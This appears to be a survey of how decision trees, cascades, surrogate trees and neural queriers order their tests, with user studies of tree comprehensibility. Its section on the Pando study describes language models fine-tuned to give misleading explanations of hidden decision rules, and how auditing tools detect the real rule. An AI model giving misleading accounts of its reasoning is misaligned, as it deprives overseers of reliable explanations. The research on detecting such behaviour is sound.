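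Looking ahead doesn't help if the method is hard to train. In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their greedy querier with two methods based on reinforcement learning, which can in principle plan ahead. The greedy querier had the highest accuracy, averaged over chains of different lengths, on all five datasets in that comparison. On news it scored 0.68, while the better of the other two scored 0.43, barely above random questions (0.42). Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning does worse because the reward comes only after a long series of questions.

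In each comparison, the inventors of the winning method ran the tests. The results are still compatible, because a greedy querier is easy to train, since it gets feedback after every question, but it fails on features that are informative only together.

### Language models as questioners

All these methods need training cases to learn which questions are useful. A language model may already contain the knowledge that fever is worth asking about when someone has a cough. *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation* (2026) uses such knowledge to choose features without training cases for the task. It cites *Learning-to-Measure*, which uses in-context learning. The model learns a new task from examples in its input, without retraining. The order of the tests then depends on those examples as well as on the model, so two hospitals that give the same model different examples could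 get different orders.

Choosing the questions is a separate task from writing or answering them. In the system for X-ray reports, Ge and colleagues used language models to extract the facts and answer the questions, but trained a small network on the reports to choose the order of the questions.

A fair test of how well a language model asks questions would compare the gain of each question with the highest gain available at that point. In the game with seven equally likely animals, "Does it have four legs?" has a gain of 0.985 bits, the maximum. "Does it have feathers?" has a gain of 0.863 bits, or 88% of the maximum, and "Is it a parakeet?" has a gain of only 0.592 bits, or 60%. A player who starts with the parakeet question may still win, so the final score doesn't measure how good the questions were.

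Published measurements of this kind are hard to find for feature acquisition, partly because nobody knows the true probabilities outside a game. Estimating them with the language model itself is risky, since its stated confidence is often too high or too low, and that error carries over to the estimated gain. Conformal information pursuit avoids part of this problem by measuring uncertainty by the size of a set of candidate answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It prefers questions that make the set smaller. Without some independent estimate, a plausible series of questions from a language model is weak evidence that it asked the most informative ones.

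### Is a chain from a neural querier transparent?

The argument for calling these chains transparent is that the predictor receives only the questions and answers. In the plain variational method, the querier also chooses each question using only the earlier questions and answers, so its choices can't convey information about the image that is missing from the chain. Many explanations of black-box models lack this guarantee.

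But the chain doesn't explain how the predictor gets from the answers to a class. In a tree, each path ends in a leaf, and the reader can look up what that leaf predicts. Here, a neural network turns the nineteen answers about a bird into probabilities, and the reader has to accept the result. Printing the probabilities after each answer shows when the prediction changed but doesn't explain why it changed.

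The order is open to a similar objection, because the proof that the querier picks the most informative question applies to a perfectly trained querier, and a reader can't tell from the chain how close the actual one comes to that. The first question can be checked in much the same way as the root of a greedy tree, by replacing it with each alternative in turn and comparing the predictor's average loss over a test set. Later questions are harder to check, since few test cases have the same earlier answers.

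The predictor accepts any set of answers, so one can also remove an answer from a finished chain and see whether the prediction changes. In a chain of almost 200 mostly negative answers about words, many could probably be removed without changing the prediction. As with the paths of a tree, a question may appear in the chain because it was a good one to ask at the time, even if its answer made no difference.

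For birds and medical images, another neural network answers the questions, so a chain can be readable and still wrong. The plain method classified a malignant tumour as benign after a chain of clear questions, two of which had false answers. A doctor could catch such an error by looking at the image, but the chain has this advantage over a bare prediction only if the doctor looks.

Using uncertainty to handle doubtful answers weakens the guarantee about hidden information. In *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, the querier receives the uncertainty of every answer, derived from the image, before it chooses its first question, so that question is no longer the same for every case. On the breast ultrasound, the plain method started with question 6 and the uncertainty-aware method with question 5. The predictor receives the list of questions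 asked as well as the answers, so its prediction could in principle depend on which questions the querier avoided. A printed chain of questions and answers wouldn't show this, but printing the uncertainties next to it would at least give the reader all the information the querier had.

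## Can a test order be recovered from a model that is not a tree?

Decision trees and information pursuit test features one at a time, so their order is easy to see. A random forest or a neural network takes in all the features of a case and returns a prediction without giving an order. To get an order from such a model, people usually train a tree to imitate it and read the order from the tree, but it is doubtful whether that order describes the original model.

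### A face detector whose order is open

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a program that finds faces in photographs. It slides a window across the picture at many positions and sizes, and classifies each window as a face or not. Its features are differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. A window of 24 by 24 pixels has more than 180,000 of them, so the learner picks a small selection, one feature at a time:

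1. Give every training window a weight.
2. For each feature, find the threshold that best separates faces from other windows. Keep the feature with the lowest weighted error, ε.
3. Lower the weights of the windows that this feature classifies correctly, so that the next choice concentrates on the mistakes.
4. After enough rounds, let the chosen features vote, each with a weight of log((1 − ε) / ε), and compare the total with a threshold.

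The first feature the learner picked compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. Viola and Jones call the initial features "meaningful and easily interpreted", but they interpret only these two. Features from early rounds had error rates of 0.1 to 0.3, while those from later rounds had rates of 0.4 to 0.5, which is close to guessing on the reweighted windows. Using natural logarithms, a feature with an error rate of 0.1 gets a vote of 2.2, and one with an error rate of 0.45 gets a vote of 0.2. An early feature therefore counts for much more than a late one, although eleven late features together can outvote it.

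The order described so far is the training order. A classifier of this kind adds up its votes, so, like a linear score, it has no evaluation order. The detector gets its evaluation order from a chain of 38 such classifiers, called a cascade. The first has one feature, the next four have 10, 25, 25 and 50, and the whole chain has 6,061. The cascade rejects a window as soon as it fails any stage. On a test set of 130 photographs, the detector evaluated an average of about 10 features per window.

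The order of the stages does not affect which windows pass. A window counts as a face only if it passes all 38 stages, so the detector would find the same faces with the stages reversed, but much more slowly. The 33 stages after the fifth have 180 features on average, and later stages have more, so the reversed detector would compute at least 180 features per window before rejecting it, instead of one. The order reflects how little computation a stage needs and how many windows it rejects, as it does when a hospital runs the cheaper of two tests first.

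The first feature responds to any dark band above a lighter one, so it doesn't show that the detector recognises eyes. When Viola and Jones tuned a classifier with only the two interpretable features to accept every face, it also accepted 40% of the windows without faces.

### Growing a surrogate tree

A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to imitate another model. The usual procedure needs only the model's answers:

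1. Collect cases, either real ones or new ones made up for the purpose.
2. Run the model on each case and use its prediction as the label, ignoring the true class.
3. Grow a tree on these labels. If too few cases reach a branch, make up more that satisfy every test on the path and have the model label those too.
4. Measure fidelity, the share of held-out cases on which the tree and the model agree.

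Step 3 gives surrogate trees an advantage over ordinary trees, whose lower tests often depend on a handful of training cases. Craven and Shavlik used this advantage in TREPAN, a program they described in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing any split, and it scores tests by Quinlan's gain ratio. It can also combine conditions into a single test, such as "at least two of these three", and the conditions within that test have no order.

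TREPAN grows the tree where the imitation is worst. It expands the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at the node. A node that 10% of cases reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05. It comes before a node that 40% of cases reach with 90% fidelity, which scores 0.04. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 tests per tree and compared the results with C4.5 trees grown on the true classes:

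| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The surrogates predicted the true class more accurately than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Training a small tree to imitate a good model can therefore make it more accurate than training it directly on the data.

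Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) went further in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, claiming that a surrogate tree that approximates the model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". Their method fits a probability distribution to the training data, draws new cases from it for each branch, and chooses splits by Gini impurity. It had higher fidelity than CART on all twelve additional tasks in their comparison.

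One of their surrogates, a tree approximating a random forest that predicts diabetes, classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician suggested that these patients had at least recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on prevention. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed that the pattern was present in the data and in the forest itself, and the check on the forest made the finding reliable.

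The trees were less dependable as a record of order, because trees extracted from the same model often differed. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them node by node. Two trees had the same feature and threshold at 52% of corresponding nodes when each split used 2,000 new cases, and at 67% when each used 20,000. The figures for an older method were 22% and 25%.

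### What fidelity leaves out

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports that they still commonly test a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the original model's. Fidelity, the share of cases where the two agree, can be high even when the surrogate reveals little about the model. If a model flags 3% of patients as high risk, a tree with a single leaf that labels everyone low risk has 97% fidelity but contains no tests. The review also describes calculating fidelity separately for each class, which would show that this tree agrees with the model on none of the high-risk patients.

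Fidelity also depends on how complicated the imitated model is. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) studies local surrogates, which imitate a model only near one case. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the imitated network had more than two or three layers, because splits on single features fit curved boundaries badly. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for asking questions about decision trees, accepts surrogates as well as original models, but its users have to assume that a surrogate's fidelity is high.

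A language model can now do much of the work of building a surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical prediction models using only queries to them. The median run took 16 minutes. The surrogates' log-odds differed from the originals' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's surrogates. An error of 0.126 could change a predicted risk of 20% to about 22%. The researchers had expected tree models to be the hardest to imitate, but neural networks were, with an average error of 0.269. The surrogates need not be trees, so even an accurate one may have no test order to recover.

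A surrogate can also match a network closely but lose its accuracy advantage over simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some had high fidelity but lost this advantage, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a network is mostly linear with a few valuable exceptions, a surrogate can achieve high fidelity by copying only the linear part.

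### Perfect fidelity with a different order

A surrogate that agreed with the model on every possible input would avoid all of these problems, but its test order would still not be the model's own. For example, a very small network might add X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1, and answer "yes" if the sum is above 1.5. This network computes the rule "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>", but like any linear score, it has no evaluation order.

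A surrogate tree grown from queries in which X<sub>1</sub> is true 90% of the time and X<sub>2</sub> half the time starts with X<sub>2</sub>, because testing X<sub>2</sub> gains 0.758 bits and testing X<sub>1</sub> only 0.093. If the two frequencies are swapped, the tree starts with X<sub>1</sub>. Both trees have 100% fidelity. The network is the same each time, so the root depends entirely on which queries the investigator happened to make.

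With more queries, the root of a surrogate tree can become perfectly stable without showing anything about how the model works. Bastani and colleagues proved that, barring ties, their trees converge to a single greedy tree as the number of queries grows, but that tree is defined by the distribution of the queries and the splitting criterion as well as by the model.

Random forests provide a more realistic example, because it is possible to convert one into a single tree exactly. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest tree that is decision equivalent to the whole forest:

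1. Collect every threshold that the forest uses. Together they cut the space of possible cases into boxes, and within a box the forest always gives the same answer.
2. Treat any block of neighbouring boxes as a separate problem. If the forest gives one answer throughout the block, it becomes a leaf.
3. Otherwise, try the thresholds that divide the block, find the smallest tree for each part, and keep the best division. Store each result for reuse, as in the exact search for the best tree.

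Three thresholds on one feature and four on another make 20 boxes and 150 blocks. Ten features with five thresholds each make about 60 million boxes. The problem is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a given forest. Vidal and colleagues still solved it for forests of ten shallow trees on six datasets.

In the paper's printed example, which classifies wheat seeds, the new tree's root uses a split that no tree in the forest has at its root. The forest has no single first test, since its trees vote and a program can run them in any order. The conversion therefore had to create an order, and it created the one that made the tree small.

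The smallest tree that matches a forest can depend on whether size is measured in levels or leaves. For a breast cancer dataset, the trees with the fewest levels had 12.5 levels and 2,279 leaves on average, while those with the fewest leaves had 18 levels and 890 leaves. Both kinds match the forest on every input, so the programmer's choice of measure can change which tree a reader gets when trying to learn what the forest tests first.

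*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes measured fidelity from this kind of exact equivalence, and suggests using exact tree search to find the most faithful surrogate of a given size. That would remove the arbitrary effects of growing a tree greedily, but the search would still choose a tree for matching the model's answers, and those answers contain no test order.

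Predictions alone may not reveal the test order even when the hidden model is a tree. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents TRA, a method that copies tree models by querying them and can certify that the copy gives the same prediction on every input. But a tree for the rule "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" gives the same predictions whichever feature it tests first, so no number of queries could show which order the original uses. An investigator would need other evidence, such as how long each answer takes or which blood tests a hospital ordered.

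### Pando: decision trees hidden in language models

With a neural network, an investigator can also examine the model's internals. Methods for this are hard to evaluate because usually nobody knows what rule the network has learned. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the rules and training models to follow them. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, each to follow a different hidden decision tree.

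The three scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film, and judging whether a request violates a policy. In the car scenario, each case describes a car with ten fields. Brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition (new or used) each have two possible values. Year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price are numbers. The model reads the description and answers "yes" or "no" to buying the car.

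Each hidden tree has a depth of 1 to 4. A tree of depth d tests the same d of the ten fields on every path, but the order can differ between branches. Each model trained on 100,000 examples, and Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of new cases.

The training also varied whether and how the models explained their answers. A third learned to add an accurate explanation to each answer, naming the fields that decided it. Another third learned to give a misleading explanation, based on a second tree with entirely different fields. The rest learned only to answer. There were 20 models for each combination of depth, explanation and scenario.

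The investigator was itself a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten random cases with the fine-tuned model's answers and wrote down the rule it suspected. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 other cases, and the score was how often it predicted the fine-tuned model's answer. In some runs GPT-5.1 also received the output of one tool:

- The model's own explanation, which Zhong and colleagues obtained by starting the answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue.
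- Gradients, which measure how strongly the balance between "yes" and "no" responds to a small change in the model's representation of each word. Adding these up over a field's words gives a score for the field.
- Relevance patching, or RelP, a refinement that traces the answer back through the network by modified rules.
- Several methods that describe the network's internal states, including sparse autoencoders, which break them down into features with verbal labels, and circuit tracing, which maps how such features affect each other.

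The table below shows the results for models without explanations. The last two rows give the F1 score, which measures how well the investigator found the right fields. It is 100% if the suspected rule names exactly the right fields, and every missing or wrong field lowers it.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with RelP | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% |
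| Accuracy with gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy with queries alone | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy with circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 73.3% |
| Fields found with RelP (F1) | 98.6% | 90.2% | 67.9% | 56.7% | 78.4% |
| Fields found with queries alone (F1) | 92.5% | 75.5% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 61.6% |

RelP and gradients helped a little with predictions and much more with finding fields. The other internal methods made almost no difference. Honest explanations helped more than any internal method. An investigator who read them reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for RelP on the same models. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy to 73.1%, below the 75.0% from queries alone.

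RelP's lead is less impressive beside another baseline, which generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that agreed with all ten answers, and took a vote among them. This baseline scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with misleading ones, where RelP scored 78.7%. It relied on the hidden rule being a tree, which an investigator of a real model would not know. But it used no information from inside the network, and it nearly matched RelP, the best method that did, on the models with misleading explanations.

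Most of the fall in accuracy with depth comes from having only ten queries. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and ten random cases reach fewer than eight of them on average. An investigator who already knew every field and threshold, and guessed at random for the unseen leaves, would be right only about 74% of the time at depth 4 and about 87% at depth 3. RelP scored well below this, with 60.8% at depth 4 and 70.9% at depth 3, so it had room to improve, but much less than its distance from 100%. Choosing the queries one at a time, as information pursuit does, would presumably cover more leaves, and Zhong and colleagues name it as a natural next step.

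### What the tools respond to

To see why gradients helped and the other methods didn't, Zhong and colleagues analysed the field scores of 80 car-purchase models, using the five fields with two values. They asked how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was, which value it had, and whether it belonged to the hidden rule:

| Share of variation explained by | RelP | Gradients | Logit lens |
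|---|---|---|---|
| Which field it is | 3.4% | 5.3% | 46.8% |
| Its value (in addition) | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Whether the rule uses it (in addition) | 55.5% | 19.0% | 2.3% |

The logit lens translates each layer's internal state into the words that state would produce. Its scores for field names differ mainly because some names score high in every model, whether or not the rule uses them. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. They produced features for "the BMW brand" when the car was a BMW, even if the brand did not affect the decision.

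One of the simplest models outputs "yes" for a car if and only if it is used. For a used white BMW from 2016 priced at $37,259, RelP gave condition the highest score (7.85), followed closely by price (6.82) and then year (4.80), although the rule does not use price or year. The investigator got such scores for ten cars, along with their averages, which makes it easier to detect when a feature scores high by accident.

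Zhong and colleagues also let a coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. After 78 attempts, accuracy on the car-purchase models had risen from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7%, and the F1 score for fields from 80.1% to 85.0%. The agent combined and reformatted the existing signals but found no new kind of signal.

### Why Pando could not have scored the order

None of these scores measures order. The investigator gets credit for predicting answers and for naming the right fields in any order. Zhong and colleagues use the trees to produce rules whose relevant fields are known, and they explicitly do not claim that the networks run decision trees internally.

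In many cases the training examples contained no information about the planted order. Suppose the rule is to buy used BMWs and new Toyotas. This is another exclusive-or rule, and the design makes such rules common. The classes have to be roughly balanced, so if two fields with equally common values both matter, the rule must be an exclusive-or. A tree that tests condition and then brand gives the same answer for every car as a tree that tests brand and then condition, so both would produce the same 100,000 training examples. A network trained only on the answers would therefore turn out the same whichever tree the researchers had drawn.

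With numeric fields, the order of tests can affect the size of the tree. If a tree compares price with one threshold for used cars and another for new ones, putting price first would take a larger tree. The other order describes the rule more compactly, but that doesn't mean the network follows it.

The models with honest explanations are an exception, because they could state an order in words. In the example that Zhong and colleagues print from the policy scenario, the explanation lists oversight, logging and risk in the same order as the path through the tree. A network could learn to reproduce such a list, but the list would not be evidence that the network examined the fields in that order.

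It isn't obvious what would count as evidence of a test order in a model that is not a tree. In a tree or a cascade, the clearest sign of an order is that the model skips some tests because an earlier result has settled the answer. Gemma doesn't show this sign, because it reads the description of all ten fields before it answers, whatever the first ones are. Its 26 layers run in sequence, and the logit lens can show at which layer "yes" overtakes "no", but this doesn't show that the network dealt with condition before brand.

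### The order in which a network learns

Networks learn some features earlier in training than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple patterns first, and sometimes to rely on them even when a more complicated pattern would be better. This learning order is easy to mistake for an evaluation order, especially because the two are the same along the paths of a greedy tree.

A linear score is enough to show the difference. Suppose a learner has to find the weights in w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, the correct weights are both 1, and the features are independent with a mean of zero. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, starts both weights at 0 and moves them in small steps that reduce the squared error. After training for a time t, each weight is

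w<sub>i</sub>(t) = 1 − e<sup>−v<sub>i</sub>t</sup>

where v<sub>i</sub> is the variance of the feature. If x<sub>1</sub> has a variance of 4 and x<sub>2</sub> a variance of 1, then at t = 0.5 the weight of x<sub>1</sub> has reached 0.86 and the weight of x<sub>2</sub> only 0.39. The learner acquires x<sub>1</sub> first. By the end of training both weights are practically 1, and the finished score adds the two terms without any order.

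Pando offers slight recent evidence that complexity matters in language models too. With the same amount of training, about 88 to 92% of the models learned their rule well enough to pass the accuracy check, and the rate was slightly lower for rules with four fields. These rates describe only the end of training, so they don't show which of the four fields a network learned first. Finding that out would require testing the model repeatedly during training.

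The order of learning matters most when two features predict the class equally well in the training data. Once a network has learned the easier one, it makes few errors, so further training does little to make it learn the other. The network can therefore end up using the easier feature even when the other is the right one.

### Classifiers that agree only on the available data

Suppose that in a dealer's records every used car costs less than $30,000 and every new car costs more. One classifier outputs "yes" for used cars, and another outputs "yes" for cars under $30,000. They agree on every record, so they are equally accurate on those records, but only the first outputs "yes" for the used BMW at $37,259. Unlike the choice between two decision-equivalent trees, the choice between these classifiers determines what happens to the next customer with an expensive used car.

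Surrogates make this harder to notice. If the model uses condition, a surrogate tree that tests price instead will still agree with the model on every one of the dealer's records. The reader then gets the wrong feature, which is worse than getting the right features in an arbitrary order.

The remedy is to query the model about cases that the records don't contain. TREPAN does this because it draws each feature's value separately, so it would generate many expensive used cars. But it also generates impossible cases, and the tree may use tests to classify them. Vidal and colleagues' exact conversions have the same problem, because they must reproduce the forest's answers even for impossible cases such as pregnant men.

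They dealt with it by deleting every split that had no training cases on one side, which reduced the trees from 567 leaves to 33 on average. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, but not on every possible case. On new cases, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6% for breast cancer, rose from 74.6% to 75.0% for diabetes, and was unchanged to three decimal places on the other four datasets. So the forest and the pruned tree did disagree on real patients, though rarely and with little effect on accuracy.

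The consequences can be larger when a model is used in new conditions. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree tested the cart's position, which in theory should not affect how to balance the pole. The simulation always started from similar positions, so position and velocity were closely related, and the controller could use one in place of the other. Bastani and colleagues warn that the controller may not work as well if the cart starts somewhere else.

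Sometimes nobody can produce a case that separates two features, such as an expensive used car, or nobody suspects which two features need separating. Looking inside the model is then more attractive, because a method like RelP might show that the answer depends on price and not on condition without needing such a case. Pando doesn't establish how well that would work. Its made-up cars combine prices and conditions freely, so its models never learned from records in which the two always go together.

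## Do people understand a classifier better when they see its order of tests?

People extract decision trees from forests and neural networks because they expect to understand a tree. In experiments, most people can follow a small tree without mistakes, but it is less clear whether the order of its tests helps them understand it. No published user study seems to have changed the order of the tests while keeping the decision rule the same. Researchers have compared large trees with small ones, and trees with other kinds of model, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of order.

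### What specialists made of early trees

In 1986, Quinlan reported that specialists who looked at learned trees for their own field often recognized little in them. He considered this the main obstacle to using learning from examples to build large expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgment.

When Kononenko and his colleagues required every test to have two outcomes, the trees were smaller and classified better, but people found them harder to understand. Shepherd had reported something similar in 1983. Quinlan attributed this to binary tests grouping unrelated values together and testing the same feature several times along a path.

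Alen Shapiro's structured induction, also from 1983, was an attempt to solve the problem. The task is first broken into intermediate questions, and the learner then grows a small tree for each. In one case, this replaced a large, completely opaque tree with a hierarchy of nine small trees, each of which made sense to an expert. An intermediate question can also improve the order of tests. In the example of the two coins, if someone proposes the feature "the coins differ", it has a gain of 1 bit, so even a greedy learner tests it before the weak hint.

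Quinlan gives no numbers for any of this. Shapiro's method also changed the size of the trees and the terms used in the tests, so the expert may have recognised the concepts more than the order of the tests. The "age of patient" case is closer to a complaint about order, because the specialists objected to the feature the learner ranked first.

### Eleven trees and 98 questions

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, measured how well people use trees. They built eleven trees, with 3 to 11 leaves, that sort animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. Everyone knows enough about animals to understand the tests. Of the 69 participants, 52 finished the whole survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. Four of the six tasks had right and wrong answers:

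| Task | Questions | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal with the tree | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to get another class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that can't fly | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

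In the other two tasks, participants rated trees and compared them in pairs.

Having to read further down the tree to answer a question slowed people down most. In the classification task, greater question depth significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18, but it didn't affect accuracy. In the second task, deeper questions also took more mouse clicks, which explains some of the extra time there. The depth of the whole tree mattered little. When participants compared two nine-leaf trees, one with two levels and one with four, only 29% saw more than a slight difference, and they were evenly split over which was better.

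These results give a reason to care about order, because order determines how far down the tree a reader has to go. With the rule "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>", a case in which only X<sub>2</sub> is false takes one test if the tree starts with X<sub>2</sub> and two if it starts with X<sub>1</sub>. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top. This advice is sensible, but they based it on different questions about trees of similar size. They did not reorder a tree and ask the same question again.

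Researchers redrew one tree with its branches in a random left-to-right arrangement. Of the participants, 42% preferred the original, which had the shallow branches on the left, fewer than 10% preferred the random version, and almost half saw no difference. Both versions had the same rule, but they also had the same sequence of tests on every path, so the comparison did not measure the effect of changing that sequence.

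Experts did better than students mainly on the harder tasks. They were right 96% of the time in the second task, compared with 83% for students, and 89% of the time in the last, compared with 64%. A person who can follow a path correctly may therefore still not see what the whole tree implies.

### Deep trees with few leaves

The participants' ratings in that survey depended mostly on the number of leaves, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating. *Measuring Interpretability for Different Types of Machine Learning Models* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2018) used linear regression to relate opinions from a questionnaire to three structural features of the models. According to Babbar and colleagues, it too found that trees with fewer leaves were easier to interpret. Among trees with the same number of leaves, it found that deep ones were easier than shallow ones.

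A deeper tree can need fewer tests on average, even though its longest paths are longer. A tree with eight leaves can be balanced, so that every case takes three tests, or it can be a chain of seven tests with an exit at each. If each test in the chain settles half of the remaining cases, the average case takes just under two tests. A chain also has only one sequence to learn. However, the regression used people's opinions of the models, and the even split over the two nine-leaf trees suggests that any preference for depth is weak or depends on the tree.

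Nor do people always want the smallest tree. Lavrač described a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

### Trees, rules and scores

Piltaver and colleagues summarise two earlier comparisons of trees with rules. In Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), 50 students compared pairs of models from three tree learners and three rule learners, and found the trees easier to understand. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave business students trees, rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid. The students classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with the tables, which don't require the reader to follow tests in order.

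Unordered rule sets have a similar advantage over ordered lists, because a reader can understand each rule on its own. In one experiment, people answered questions about unordered sets faster and more accurately than about lists. The two kinds of model came from different learners and contained different rules, so the order may not have been the only cause of the difference.

A rule in a list also depends on the rules above it, which makes the list's predictions harder to explain. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that finding a sufficient reason for a list's prediction is NP-hard, so people generally can't do it. This matters little for a list of six rules, but it shows that the reasons for a prediction can be complicated even when the procedure is simple.

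Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared trees with linear scores, which have no order at all. Their 340 online participants tried to predict a neural network's answers about wines or mushrooms. Some saw a surrogate tree with two or three levels, some saw a list of weights, and others saw a mixture. In some trials the explanation was visible, and in others people had to rely on memory:

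| | Tree visible | Tree from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

Guessing would have given 50%. The tree agreed with the network on 90% of cases, so someone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90%. With the weights, people did about as well from memory as with the explanation in front of them. On wine, people working from memory scored higher with the weights than with the tree (72.3% against 63.9%), but on mushrooms, people who could see the explanation scored much higher with the tree than with the weights (78.7% against 65.6%).

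Interviews with 24 students in the same project suggest why trees are harder to remember. To use a tree from memory, the students recalled each test and its threshold in order, starting at the root. One wrong number could send them down the wrong branch. When someone adds up weights, forgetting a small one often doesn't change the classification.

Other studies mostly show that the best format depends on the reader and the task. Bastani and colleagues asked machine-learning graduate students to find high-risk groups and work out what would change a prediction. The students did at least as well with the extracted trees as with the alternatives. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read four kinds of formula or rule for financial decisions and correctly identified a feature's effect in 92 to 100% of answers. Their preferences differed much more, with finance and risk professionals choosing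 a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and AI researchers choosing a system of points in 72%.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

The order of tests is easy to follow in some models because their form is restricted. A fast-and-frugal tree applies one test at a time, and every test has at least one outcome that ends the process. A tree with m tests has m + 1 exits, one for each test and a second for the last.

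The three-question tree for the Michigan hospital that was sending too many patients to coronary care is a well-known example:

1. Is there a change in the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If no, a regular bed is enough.
3. If yes, does the patient have any of five other warning signs? If yes, coronary care. If no, a regular bed.

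A patient with an ST change needs only the first question. Without an ST change, a patient who complains mainly of breathlessness needs two questions, and one with chest pain needs all three.

The rule is "an ST change, or chest pain together with another warning sign". The tree's format requires the ST question to come first, but the second and third questions could be swapped without changing any decision. If the tree started with chest pain, neither answer would be enough to decide the case, because a patient without chest pain could still have an ST change. Asking about chest pain second makes sense because it takes one question, while the other signs may take five.

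The exits also depend on which mistakes are worse. Suppose the hospital asked the same questions in the same order but sent everyone without an ST change to a regular bed, and sent the rest to coronary care if they had either chest pain or another warning sign. Everyone this tree sent to coronary care would also be sent there by the original tree, but it would miss every patient with chest pain and a warning sign but no ST change. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer showed in 2011 that, more generally, when two fast-and-frugal trees ask the same questions in the same order, the first exit where they differ determines which tree more readily classifies cases as high risk. An early "high risk" exit may therefore reflect a hospital's fear of missing a heart attack as well as the strength of the evidence.

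The restriction doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. In the same researchers' simulations, fast-and-frugal trees performed about as well as much more elaborate methods, and they predicted new cases best when there were fewer than about 80 cases to learn from. A more flexible model is more likely to match them when the dataset is large.

Researchers have also used these trees to describe how people decide, for example how British judges choose between bail and jail. But, as with surrogate trees, predicting the decisions correctly doesn't show the order in which the judges considered the facts.

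### Falling rule lists

Wang and Rudin introduced falling rule lists in 2015. Each rule in these ordered lists gives a probability no higher than that of the rule before it. In medicine, the group at highest risk comes first, so a doctor can stop reading when the risk is too low to act on.

Quinlan's fourteen mornings can provide a short one, with the probability that a morning is suitable:

1. Overcast: 100% (4 of 4 mornings).
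2. Otherwise, normal humidity: 80% (4 of 5).
3. Otherwise: 20% (1 of 5).

Each percentage describes only the mornings that reach the rule. If humidity came first, its rule would cover seven mornings, six of them suitable (86%). The overcast rule would then cover the two remaining overcast mornings, both suitable, and the probability would rise to 100%. Probabilities aren't allowed to rise down the list, so overcast has to come first. With a cut-off of 50%, both orders classify each morning the same way, but only the order with overcast first shows that each rule's probability is at least as high as those of the rules after it.

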